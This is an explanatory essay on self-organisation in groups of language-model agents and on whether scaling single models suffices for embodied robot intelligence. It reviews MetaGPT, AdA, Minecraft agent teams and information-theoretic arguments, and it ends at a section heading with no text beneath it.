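# Self-organisation in groups of language-model agents, and whether scaling single models is enough for embodied intelligence

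## The claim and the terms in it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue a given passage. Current LLMs can also read images, write programs and operate software. Developers often run several together and let them exchange messages. Self-organisation means that roles, order or agreement form through the members' interaction, without a designer or leader imposing them. Some researchers believe that groups of language models already do this in a rudimentary way. A broader idea about robots builds on this belief, namely that machines able to act competently in the physical world might come from many interacting agents rather than from ever larger single models.

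Wang and Liu (2025), in *Conceptual Framework Toward Embodied Collective Adaptive Intelligence*, make a tentative case for the collective side. They see early signs of collective adaptivity, a group's ability to reorganise itself while in use, in language models and open-ended agents. An open-ended agent trains or runs in an environment with no fixed list of tasks, so it has to keep adapting. They cite MetaGPT, in which language-model agents play the roles of a software company, and AdA, an agent that adapts to unfamiliar tasks in a simulated world. They also suggest that systems built from repeated, efficient modules may do better than a monolithic model (one network trained for all tasks) of the same size or larger.

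Wang and Liu posted the paper in May 2025 and revised it that July. In the May text, they concede that collective adaptivity "remains limited", that group behaviour markedly different from individual behaviour has yet to appear in practice, and that their framework lacks robust validation. The claim is a research proposal with two precedents rather than a finding.

The opposing view is that one general model, given more data and computing power, takes over what separate parts used to do. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robot learning to develop as language modelling did, with large-scale training by imitation followed by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) in simulation. Vedder appeals to the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually outperform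 methods built on human insight. Vedder also grants that robotics has no equivalent of the internet as a source of data, and that present robot models are unreliable. Xiaomi (2026), introducing its own robot model, likewise says that robotics has not yet benefited from scaling laws because data is scarce. Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a model's error to its size, data or computing power.

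OpenAI acted on a similar belief in November 2026. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported that the company had dissolved its stand-alone robotics team and moved the researchers elsewhere after finding that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the move to mean that OpenAI now sees robotics as one more application of general intelligence. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, so the reorganisation is weak evidence that the belief is correct.

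Test results are more direct evidence. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated manipulation tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 57.1% of cases with a single try. The best listed vision-language-action model, a type that developers train specially for robots, scored 28.0%. FLUX 3 Action, a specialised model of another type, scored 42.9%.

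### Agents, groups and single models

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, in which it observes, decides and acts through tools or a body. The model alone only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the code that calls the model, carries out its chosen action and feeds the result back. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into three steps. The agent picks an action based on its history *h*, *α* = *π*(*h*). The environment returns an observation, *o* = *E*(*α*). The harness then appends both to the history, and the loop repeats. An agent looking for a bug in a program might search the files, read the results, change a line and run the tests, choosing each step based on everything before it.

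In a single-agent system, one model instance does all the reasoning in one continuous context, the text available to the model. As Kim and colleagues point out, giving such a system tools or having it criticise its own answers does not make it a group, because one instance still makes every decision. A multi-agent system consists of several LLM agents that influence one another through messages or a shared environment. Agents can also coordinate without messages through what biologists call stigmergy, leaving traces in the shared environment for others to find, as ants do with scent trails.

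The label "multi-agent" is a poor guide to how a system works. Kim and colleagues apply it even to agents that work in isolation and have their outputs merged at the end. Such agents cannot self-organise, because none of them affects another. *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2025) adds that many LLM systems sold as agentic lack coordination, cooperation and negotiation, and are closer to one agent calling tools or other models in sequence.

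"Monolithic" and "multi-agent" are also compatible terms, although people in the debate often treat them as opposites. "Monolithic" describes the network, while "multi-agent" describes how many instances are running and whether they interact. For example, ten copies of one general model that bargain over a task are a multi-agent system with only one trained network.

### Intelligence with a body

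Embodied intelligence is the ability to perceive and act through a physical or simulated body in a closed loop with the surroundings. The loop matters because a robot that reaches for a cup changes what its camera sees, and its next movement has to account for the change. The idea is much older than language models. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (AEI Team, 2026) traces it to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who denied that a robot needs a central model that builds a complete description of the world before it acts. Brooks layered simple behaviours and let competence come from constant interaction with the environment.

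A vision-language-action model takes images and instructions and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a network that already connects pictures with words and train it further on large sets of robot recordings. Physical Intelligence trained a recent example, *π0.7* (2026), on data from many different robots, on human data and on recordings of robots acting by themselves. This single model folded laundry, made espresso and built boxes about as well as the company's earlier specialist models for each job. When asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations, it made some false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

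*JustRUA* (2026) distinguishes such models from a newer line of work, in which a general-purpose model with no robot training controls the robot. It is doubtful that GPT-6 Astra fits that description, because Vedder writes that its pretraining included first-person recordings of people and recordings of humans steering robots remotely. If so, Astra's scores show that scaling succeeds with robot data included, but not that language skill alone is enough to control a body.

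Some positions fall between a single network and a group of agents. Some engineers use a general model to plan and a specialised model to execute, which *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) classes as a hybrid. The AEI Team go further than Wang and Liu and deny outright that scaling a robot's network alone is enough, but they propose a better loop of perceiving, planning, acting and reflecting, which a single robot could run. Someone can therefore doubt the monolithic model without believing in collectives, so the case for collectives needs its own evidence.

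### Three agents and one kitchen

Suppose three LLM agents run a simulated household, and one of them has to cook every evening. If the designer assigns the cooking to agent B in the instructions, B cooks every evening and the household is orderly from the start. This is assigned structure, in which a designer or a coordinating agent fixes the roles, the order of work or the lines of command.

In the second household, the only instruction is that dinner should be on the table at seven. On the first evening, A and C both start cooking and get in each other's way. They exchange messages. By the fifth evening, B cooks, A shops, and nobody discusses it any more. Someone who saw only the fifth evening could not tell the two households apart. They differ in how the division of work came about, and seeing that requires a record of the earlier evenings.

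De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, define self-organisation as a process in which a system acquires and maintains structure by itself, adapts to change, and receives no control from outside. The system may take in outside information, but not instructions about what to do with it. This definition fits the second household. De Wolf and Holvoet stress that whether a system qualifies depends on where one draws its boundary, which is hard to do with language models. "Dinner is at seven" is information and "B cooks" is control, but "hold a vote on who cooks" lies somewhere between. The models' training data also includes a great deal about how people divide chores. If B cooks in every run, even when the agents cannot exchange messages, the arrangement came from the training or the wording of the instructions, not from interaction.

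Emergence differs from self-organisation. In De Wolf and Holvoet's sense, a system shows emergence when interaction among its parts produces a coherent pattern in the whole that is new relative to the parts. If the three agents discuss the matter and write a rota, they have organised themselves, but the rota is not emergent because each agent represents the whole pattern. If each agent instead follows a private habit, such as cooking whenever the kitchen is empty and it has not cooked for two days, a steady three-day rotation may result that no agent represents. The group would then show both emergence and self-organisation. Emergence can also occur without self-organisation. De Wolf and Holvoet's example is the volume of a gas, which results from the interaction of its particles while the amount of order stays constant.

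A group with a leader inside it is a borderline case. PosoMAS's *Self-Organisation*, an entry in a guide to designing multi-agent systems, reports a distinction between "weak" self-organisation, in which a central member creates the structure, and a "strong" form. Roles that a coordinating agent hands out are better counted as assigned structure, whoever put the coordinator in place. If the agents chose the coordinator, only that choice was self-organised, not the roles the coordinator then handed out.

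### Four marks of a collective that adapts

Wang and Liu want more than a settled rota. They start from what they call specialist collectives, which train on one task, with fixed patterns of coordination, and then perform that task. A generalist collective has trained on many tasks and can deal with various ones straight away. An adaptive collective goes on changing its size, its connections and its functions while in use, beyond anything its designers anticipated. It should have at least four features:

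1. Task and topology adaptation. The group copes with tasks unlike those it trained on and with different patterns of who works with whom.
2. Collective resilience. After losing members, the group re-adapts and still completes unfamiliar tasks.
3. Collective scalability. After gaining members, the group re-adapts and handles more complex unfamiliar tasks.
4. Self-assembly. From any initial arrangement, the group organises itself into a structure that suits the task.

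These requirements are demanding. Wang and Liu ask for re-adaptation, so a household that survives the loss of its cook because a spare cook was standing by does not qualify, since that is redundancy. Adding a fourth agent does not count as scalability if it only gets the same dinner ready sooner. The list is also lenient in one respect, because a capable dispatcher could achieve adaptation, resilience and scalability by reassigning the work each time. Only self-assembly requires the members to organise themselves, and the list does not include cost.

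Wang and Liu also sketch how such a group might work. At every step each agent computes

(*φ*, *a*, *m*, *g*) = *f*(*o*, *a*′, *r*′, *M*′, *φ*′, *g*′; *θ*)

where primes mark values from the step before. The agent takes in its own partial observation *o*, its last action *a*′, the last reward *r*′ and the messages *M*′ that reached it. It puts out a new action *a*, a message *m*, an updated internal state *φ* and a position *g*. The position decides whom it hears: messages arrive only from agents within a set distance, and only from the nearest few of those. By shifting *g*, agents rewire the group, and this is how self-assembly is supposed to happen.

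Every agent has the same function *f* and parameters *θ*. Wang and Liu allow *f* to be a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, so their collective could consist of many copies of one large model. The disagreement with the scaling view is then about whether additional computing power should go into a bigger *f* or into more copies of *f* and more communication between them.

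### Three questions that people run together

To test whether groups of LLM agents self-organise, an experimenter has to leave the roles open, check that order increases over time, and check that it doesn't appear when the agents cannot influence one another. A positive result would be interesting in itself, but it would not show that the group is good at anything, because agents can settle into roles and still do their task badly.

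A fair test of whether self-organisation adds capability gives the group and the single model the same budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), steps or calls. Otherwise the group may do better only because three agents use more computing power than one, and a single model also tends to improve when it may think longer or try again. Another useful baseline is best-of-N, in which N agents work separately and the experimenter keeps the best result. If a group whose members communicate cannot beat that, the communication has added nothing. Kim and colleagues complain that earlier evaluations often compared systems with different prompts, tools or budgets, so nobody could tell what had caused the difference. They also explain that a group might do worse because its members must summarise what they know in messages, which loses some information, whereas a single agent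 has its whole history in view. However, a group can explore several paths at once. To attribute a gain to self-organisation in particular, the experimenter also needs to compare the group with one whose roles are assigned.

These findings may not carry over to robots, because a robot that is falling over can't wait for a reply the way agents exchanging text can. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had Astra control a simulated walking robot for 30 seconds of simulated time. The run took 250 calls to the model at an average of 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours, and the simulator paused the physics during every call. Such delays are a problem for a single general model, and would be worse for a team that had to confer before each step.

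Results from several robots need a further check for whether they show collective competence or only pooled experience. *Physical AI* (2026) makes this distinction. It also relays the roboticist Amanda Prorok's case for specialised, interdependent robots over the same generalist model in each. Robots can pool experience without coordinating, because many can contribute recordings to one training set and each can then run the improved model alone. Memory shared during use is a less clear case. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) proposes teams that share their skills, their knowledge of the surroundings and the progress of the task. Its case study, which it does not present as a full evaluation, found that a newly added robot can benefit from the team's merged memory. Scalability in Wang and Liu's sense would require the new robot to help the team take on harder work than it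 could manage before.

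## The two studies first cited as early signs

Wang and Liu cite MetaGPT as a sign that "emergent task coordination can arise without explicit programming" in language models, and AdA as the corresponding sign in open-ended agents. Both systems are from 2023 and no longer current, but the case for collectives started from them.

### A software company with five fixed roles

When language models chain their answers together, one model's mistake easily becomes the next one's premise. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, tried to prevent this with standard operating procedures, the written routines by which human firms divide and check their work. They defined five roles and gave each a goal, constraints and tools. For example, the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code. A project passes through the roles in a set order:

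1. The product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, with goals, user stories and a survey of competing products.
2. The architect turns the requirements into a design, which lists the files, the data structures and the interfaces between the parts.
3. The project manager breaks the design into tasks, one for each code file.
4. The engineer writes the code, runs it against tests and repairs it, with at most three retries.
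5. The quality-assurance engineer writes further tests and looks for remaining bugs.

One example is a small tool that shows the colour under the mouse pointer. The product manager compared five existing colour pickers, and the architect chose the programming libraries and listed four files to write.

The agents communicate by publishing documents in a shared message pool, and each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs. The architect, for instance, follows the requirements document but has little use for the test reports. An agent starts work once everything it depends on has arrived. Hong and colleagues chose documents over conversation because a message that passes through several speakers gets distorted, as in the game of telephone, and because they wanted to rule out idle chatter.

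### The coding results

Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT, using GPT-4, on two sets of short programming tasks: HumanEval, which has 164, and MBPP, which has 427. MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the HumanEval tasks and 87.7% of the MBPP tasks at the first attempt. They used OpenAI's published HumanEval score of 67% for GPT-4 alone, so the apparent gain on HumanEval is about 19 percentage points.

This gain is much smaller when measured against results in an appendix to the same paper. Hong and colleagues ran GPT-4 alone five times in each of three set-ups. It averaged 72.4% with the plain task, 80.0% with an added instruction to reply only in code, and 81.2% when a script extracted the code from its reply. MetaGPT beats the best of these by less than five points. Running and repairing the code, which a single agent can also do, contributed 4.2 points. Subtracting that leaves less than one point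 on HumanEval that the division into roles could explain, though this estimate is rough because the experiments may have differed in other ways.

The roles look more useful on bigger jobs. Hong and colleagues assembled 70 software projects, such as small games and data visualisations, and used seven of them to compare MetaGPT with ChatDev, a group of agents that work by conversation. On a scale from 1 (does not run) to 4 (flawless), MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25, though MetaGPT used about 60% more tokens. In a separate test on two tasks, an engineer agent working alone scored 1.0 and cost $0.915. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the score to 4.0 and the cost to $1.385.

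Two tasks are very few, but a jump from 1.0 to 4.0 is large, and planning a program first plausibly improves it. The test cannot separate the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of the documents they write. One agent could write the requirements, the design and the task list itself before coding.

### What the designers left to the agents

MetaGPT is like the home in the household example where the instructions say that B cooks. Hong and colleagues fixed the roles, their order, the format of every document and which documents each role reads. The project manager hands out the coding tasks during the run, but that is also assigned structure. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues also distinguish teams with assigned roles and protocols from open-ended settings, where the question is what structure arises from the agents' interactions.

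The best case for calling MetaGPT self-organised is the message pool. The architect begins when a requirements document arrives, without a dispatcher, much as an ant responds to a scent trail. But the order of work follows from dependencies that the designers wrote down, so it would be the same on the hundredth project as on the first. Someone watching the pool might still conclude that the order had formed by itself.

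Wang and Liu's phrase "without explicit programming" is fair in a narrow sense, because people designed the company but the agents decided which files the colour tool needed and how they should fit together. This shows that a language model can plan flexibly within a role, but it isn't evidence that the group organised itself.

Hong and colleagues make no such claim either. They discuss self-organisation in an appendix on future directions, where they note that real teams often change their procedures as they work. Their example of such a system comes from another paper, on a "society of mind" in which agents earn money for contributing to a success. The closest MetaGPT comes to this is an experimental feature in which every agent reviews the feedback from earlier projects and rewrites the constraints in its own instructions, while the rules for communication stay the same.

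### AdA and the world it trained in

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, short for "adaptive agent", which was trained at DeepMind by reinforcement learning. AdA is not a language model. It was not trained on internet text, and it receives its goals in a small artificial code.

AdA operates in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world of ramps, plateaus and coloured objects. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced the original version, in which a task combines a game, a world and a set of other players. Bauer and colleagues added production rules; for instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The player may see the rules in full, in part or not at all. Goals, objects and rules combine into more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, so an agent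 cannot memorise the answers.

In one task, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys the ingredients if the player brings the wrong pair together. The player has to experiment, and a mistake can make the goal unreachable for the rest of the attempt.

Each attempt, or trial, lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA's memory does not, so it can use what it learned in the first trial during the second. During training, AdA received between one and six trials per task, and reinforcement learning adjusted its network to collect as much reward as possible over all of them. This method, called meta-reinforcement learning, slowly trains a network that can then learn new tasks quickly. After training, the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) stay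 fixed, and any further improvement comes from what AdA remembers of earlier trials.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Bauer and colleagues therefore used an automatic curriculum. One version compares AdA with a player that does nothing, and drops tasks on which doing nothing works well or AdA already succeeds too often. The version they used for the main agent keeps an archive of up to 1,000 tasks that still seem to have something to teach. It ranks them by how wrong AdA's expectations were, using the average over the last trial of

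|*r* + *γv*′ − *v*|

Here *v* is the future reward the network predicted at one step, *r* is the reward it then received, *v*′ is its prediction at the next step, and *γ* is a factor slightly below one that discounts later rewards. A large value means AdA's prediction was far off. The last trial counts because large values are normal in early trials, while the agent is still exploring. As AdA improved, the archive filled with more complex tasks, although the curriculum had no explicit rule for raising the difficulty.

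### How well AdA adapted

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks it had not seen in training. They varied the number of trials it received and measured its score in the last one. On more than 80% of the tasks, the score rose with the number of trials, which shows that AdA was learning during the trials. In the black-cube task, it tried combinations of objects until it found the right one, then collected the objects by a shorter route in later trials.

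For comparison, 100 people played 30 tasks that the researchers had written by hand, after practising on 23 others to learn the controls. Both the people and AdA scored higher with more trials, and AdA improved at least as steeply on most tasks. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one where the player must use a third object to push two others together, because touching them destroys them. AdA did better on a task that required very precise handling. Some players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The results support the claim that AdA learns about as fast as people in XLand, but they are weak evidence about tasks outside it.

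### Larger networks and longer memories

The next experiments are directly relevant to the dispute over scaling. Bauer and colleagues varied the size of AdA's Transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters and trained each version for the same number of steps. Larger networks scored higher, roughly along a power law, and their advantage grew when they had more trials to adapt in. Lengthening the memory from 600 to 4,200 time steps had a similar effect, as did enlarging the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion. The larger of the two networks tested on both pools gained more from the bigger one.

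Larger networks did not always do better. The 265-million-parameter network did poorly when it trained from scratch, and overtook a 23-million-parameter one only after an already trained small network had guided it through its first 4 billion steps. When Bauer and colleagues gave each network the same total amount of computation, the best one had about 57 million Transformer parameters, and bigger ones did worse. The biggest could complete only 5 billion training steps, against 97 billion for the smallest. They suspected that this was partly because the code for running the agent in its world was inefficient. When they counted only the computation used for learning, larger networks still did better.

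These results mostly favour the rival view. The adaptation that impressed Wang and Liu came from one network with a memory, and it improved when that network grew. Bauer and colleagues draw the same conclusion and expect the future to involve "increasingly large models". The equal-budget result shows that making a network larger can stop helping, but it doesn't support the case for collectives, because the alternative was a smaller single network. To test Wang and Liu's suggestion that small repeated modules may beat a monolithic model, researchers would have to use the same budget for several small interacting networks.

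One experiment suggests that groups could be useful even if scaling single models is enough. In a world made up of a single empty room, networks above 42 million Transformer parameters started to do worse. With thousands of different landscapes, performance kept rising up to at least 75 million parameters. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of agents had learned from different teachers. Bauer and colleagues infer that a large network needs a complex world to learn from, and that other agents may be a good source of complexity. If so, the group would help with training, but the resulting ability would still belong to a single network.

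### Two players and no assigned roles

AdA's two-player tasks are better evidence for self-organisation than anything in MetaGPT, though Wang and Liu do not single them out. Bauer and colleagues trained a separate version of AdA on an even mixture of one-player tasks and two-player tasks in which both players had the same goal. AdA's training partners came from a pool that began with a player acting at random and gained a copy of AdA after every 500 million frames of training, so the partners varied widely in skill.

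After training, two copies of AdA played unfamiliar tasks together. In the first trials, they explored, sometimes separately and sometimes side by side. Once they had found a solution, they divided the work and passed objects to each other, for instance over a wall. The reward depended only on the shared goal, so nobody had told them to divide the work or who should do which part. They could not send messages, and each saw the other only through its own camera. This fits the definition of self-organisation fairly well, because the designers left the roles open and the agents' behaviour became more ordered from trial to trial.

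The evidence that cooperation improved performance is less clear. Bauer and colleagues compared two copies of AdA with one copy whose partner acted at random, using 216 tasks that one player could solve alone. The two copies scored far higher, but a random partner can hinder AdA by wasting an object that the task requires or triggering a rule that makes the goal impossible. Two competent players can also fetch two objects at once, even if they ignore each other. A fairer test of coordination would pair AdA with a competent partner that works on the task without reacting to AdA.

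Both players were also copies of one network, the larger of the two main versions of AdA, which has 533 million parameters in total. The pair was a multi-agent system built on a monolithic model, so its success is compatible with both views. The experiment covers little of what Wang and Liu require of an adaptive collective. The group always had two members, so the researchers did not test how it coped with losing or gaining one.

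### What Wang and Liu can reply

Wang and Liu could fairly object that this asks too much of two citations. In their short conceptual article, they acknowledge that collective adaptivity is still rare, and that most current systems can neither cope gracefully when a part fails nor shift their resources as circumstances change. On this reading, each study shows one component of collective adaptivity. MetaGPT has many language models working on one product, and AdA has a network that adapts while in use. The agent that Wang and Liu propose resembles AdA with communication added.

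This is a good defence of the citations as motivation, but it does not extend to the article's closing claim that the path forward lies "not in scaling monolithic models". MetaGPT did not test that claim, and AdA is evidence against it.

Wang and Liu also offer an explanation for why better examples are scarce. Today's graphics processors are good at pushing data through one large network in a single direction. In a collective, the parts pass messages back and forth and must wait for one another, which makes the work hard to run in parallel. Such a system may need more memory and computation than a single network even if it has fewer parameters in total. Collectives may therefore not have been tested fairly. But if Wang and Liu are right, a collective on present hardware is also at a disadvantage in any comparison that gives both systems equal computing resources, and they do not estimate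 how much new hardware would change this.

### Open-ended agents since AdA

Later open-ended agents include both single models and groups. The clearest single-model successor is SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025), which Google DeepMind built from a small version of its Gemini model. It plays commercial video games as a person would, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. On games it had trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players, though it still lagged in combat and in gathering resources. It could also act in games it had never seen and in photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, generated on demand. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduces a newer version of that world generator.

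SIMA 2 can also improve by itself in an unfamiliar world. One model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and a third model scores the attempts, which then serve as training material. The three models interact, but the SIMA Team fixed each one's role, and only SIMA 2 acts in the world. As with AdA, the skill ends up in a single network.

On the group side, *Project Sid* (2024) and *TerraLingua* (2026) placed populations of LLM agents in simulated worlds to see what social order would form. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) gave four agents a definite goal, which was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, in a newly generated Minecraft world. The agents had a chat channel and a shared memory, and nobody assigned them roles. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they died 605 times. Tom's Hardware's *Google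 DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* gives an estimated token cost of $520.

The agents did unequal shares of the work. One gathered supplies and destroyed six of the ten crystals that heal the dragon, another built the portal to the underworld that the team had to cross, and a third struck the final blow. Agents also recovered the belongings of teammates who had died. Over the whole run, they wrote 2,783 programs and sent only 229 chat messages, about one for every twelve programs.

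This comes much closer than MetaGPT to what Wang and Liu had in mind, because language-model agents worked out a division of labour during a task that lasted more than a day. Faldor and colleagues describe it as the first time AI agents have completed the game without help. However, one successful run cannot show how much the teamwork contributed, since that would take comparisons at equal budget. All four agents also ran on the same large model, and they moved their characters by writing programs for a ready-made software library. SIMA 2 has to work from the screen image and press the keys itself, so it faces more of the problem that a robot's controller has to solve.

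## Theoretical arguments for one model and for many

Theory can narrow down when a group could do better than a single agent, even without an equal-budget comparison for the Minecraft team.

### A message contains no more than its source

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent has an advantage because it does not need to condense its knowledge into messages. A single agent answers from the full context, *C*. In a group, the agents condense what they know into messages, *M*, and the agent that gives the final answer works from *M*. The first premise is that anyone who held the whole context could have written the messages, so *M* = *g*(*C*). The function *g* may involve chance, but it has no access to the correct answer, *Y*, except through *C*.

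The rest is information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. If *Y* is equally likely to be any of four things, its entropy *H*(*Y*) is 2 bits. *H*(*Y*|*C*) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows *C*. The difference between the two, *I*(*Y*;*C*), is the information that *C* carries about *Y*. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

*I*(*Y*;*C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*;*M*)

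The usual proof adds up the information in *C* and *M* together in two ways:

*I*(*Y*;*C*) + *I*(*Y*;*M*|*C*) = *I*(*Y*;*M*) + *I*(*Y*;*C*|*M*)

The second term on the left is the information the messages add for someone who already has the context. It is zero because the messages came from the context. The last term on the right is the information the context adds for someone who has only the messages. It cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

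More information does not automatically mean fewer mistakes, so Tran and Kiela prove that part separately. Let *P*(*X*) be the lowest error rate that any decision rule can achieve when it sees only *X*. Suppose a group has found the best rule for answering from its messages. An agent with the full context can write those messages itself and apply the same rule, and it will then be wrong exactly as often as the group. It may also have a better rule available. Therefore

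*P*(*C*) ≤ *P*(*M*)

Tran and Kiela present this as a result about equal budgets of reasoning tokens, but their proof doesn't include a budget, even though a single agent that writes every agent's messages must also do all of their work. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, fill part of this gap. They model the agents as Transformers that produce one token at a time, and prove that a single agent can simulate each member of a group in turn with the same total computation, up to a constant factor. That factor could still matter in practice, since an agent that needed three times as many tokens would lose a comparison at equal token budgets.

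Conversely, *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a group can reproduce any single agent exactly if its messages can be as long as necessary, because each member can forward everything it has. Any real advantage of one design over the other must therefore come from errors in reading and communicating, or from the resources they use.

### When the context gets too long

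The second premise is that the single agent makes ideal use of its context. *P*(*C*) describes the best possible rule, and a real model may be far from it, because language models often overlook or confuse details in long texts. Tran and Kiela allow for this by replacing *C* with a degraded version. The inequality guarantees that *C* is at least as informative as *M*, but not that the degraded version is. A group whose members each read something short and clean could therefore do better than the single agent, and in some of Tran and Kiela's tests the group did so when the context was heavily corrupted. *PACE* (2026) lists two conditions for the argument: the total number of reasoning tokens is fixed, and the single agent does not reason worse as its context grows.

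Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn the second condition into a calculation. Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction at a time. They measure the difficulty of a step by the negative logarithm of its chance of success, so that the difficulties of successive steps add up. For a context of *c* tokens, they assume a difficulty of

0.002 + 0.000005*c*

The instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. A single agent then fails about 1% of the time on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th.

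Now suppose a chain of agents does the work, with a fresh agent taking over after every five transactions and starting from a 300-token summary by its predecessor. Each handover adds 0.02 to the difficulty, roughly a 2% chance of losing something vital. With these figures, the single agent completes a ledger of ten transactions 84% of the time, and the chain 85%. For a hundred transactions, the single agent succeeds about once in 50,000 attempts, and the chain 16% of the time. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible, but they also measured both effects on a real ledger task and correctly predicted that the chain would do better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions.

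This advantage of groups is smaller than it appears, because a single agent can also summarise its finished work and clear it from the context. Anchan and Sen describe this as decomposition without a second agent. The summaries have the same drawbacks and bring the same benefit. The advantage comes from the fresh context, which doesn't require self-organisation.

Yu and colleagues expect even this advantage to shrink as models improve. In the notation above, they write the gain from passing on a message instead of the full context as

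*H*(*C*|*M*) − *β*[*I*(*Y*;*C*) − *I*(*Y*;*M*)]

The first term is how much of the context the message leaves out, and the bracket is how much useful information is lost with it. The weight *β* increases with the ability of the model that reads the message. A short message helps a weak model because irrelevant text easily distracts it, but a strong model can find what it needs in the full context, so shortening the message mainly deprives it of useful information. The formula seems right that stronger models benefit less from short messages, but it counts every omitted bit as a benefit, even one that would not have distracted the model, so it's a poor guide to the size of the gain.

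A deeper problem is that the data processing inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, to whom an encrypted letter is as informative as the plain text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure for readers with limited computing power. For them, decrypting the letter creates usable information, and the inequality no longer holds. A message from another agent can therefore be very helpful even if all its information was already in the context. But it helps because of the computation that went into it, which a single agent with the same computing budget could also have done.

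### What a second robot can see

The argument fails more completely when the members of a group have different sources of information. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of four rooms. Robot A can see rooms 1 and 2, so it finds the object half the time. Otherwise it has to guess between rooms 3 and 4, so it errs in a quarter of all cases. If robot B can see rooms 3 and 4 and the two share what they see, they never err. B's view is not a function of A's context, so *M* = *g*(*C*) is false and the theorem does not apply.

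More reasoning could not have fixed this for A. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) divide a planner's error rate into the lowest rate its information allows and the excess that comes from using that information badly. Reviewing a plan can reduce only the excess, and A's lowest possible rate is 25% until it learns something new. Similarly, *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that when agents discuss a question in rounds, their joint information about the evidence cannot grow between rounds unless someone consults the evidence again. If B also looked into rooms 1 and 2, the robots would still be wrong a quarter of the time, however long they conferred.

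A very short message can be enough if it contains the right information. Suppose B can send only one bit. If B reports whether the object is in room 3, A can always find it, because an object that is in none of the first three rooms must be in the fourth. If B instead reports whether it can see the object, A learns nothing, because it can already work that out from its own view. Ao and colleagues describe the same problem in scheduling, where a specialist can report whether one particular provider is free or whether any provider is free. The two reports may be equally short and accurate but leave the coordinator with different amounts of work.

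Defenders of the single model have a good reply: connect both cameras to it. The context then covers all four rooms, and Tran and Kiela's premise holds again. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) supports this reply by proving that a team's planning problem reduces to that of a single agent when communication is free. The second robot is useful because of its camera, and the example gives no reason for it to have its own model. The case for a second model therefore depends on bandwidth, delay and failure.

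Limited bandwidth favours processing some data where it is collected. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, and B needed to send only one bit. But B can only choose that bit if it knows what A needs. With the full image, A could also answer questions that nobody had thought of when they designed the messages.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues find that dividing the input among agents can reduce the number of steps that have to happen one after another, depending on the task. For example, a single agent takes about 1,024 steps to follow the effect of 1,024 successive instructions. If 16 agents each work out the combined effect of 64 instructions and then merge their results in pairs, the group takes about 68 steps, 64 for the instructions and 4 for the merging. Other tasks don't divide like this. To find a friend of someone's boss, the group has to identify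 the boss first, and splitting the facts among more agents adds messages without saving time in the worst case. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that a group cannot get this kind of speed-up with a fixed number of messages, so robots on a slow or unreliable network may be unable to get it.

If a central model fails, everything that depends on it can fail too. EPFL's *Resource-sharing boosts robotic resilience* describes a robot made of folding modules that crossed difficult terrain after one module had lost its power, sensing and wireless communication, because neighbouring modules shared theirs. If a robot has ten modules that each work with a probability of 99%, and it needs all ten, it works about 90% of the time. If it can cope with the loss of any one, this rises to 99.6%. But operators can also keep a spare copy of a central model, and the EPFL robot shows the value of redundant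 hardware rather than of many models. The strongest case for local control is that a robot may lose its connection and have to act sensibly within the next second.

### Sutton's case for general methods

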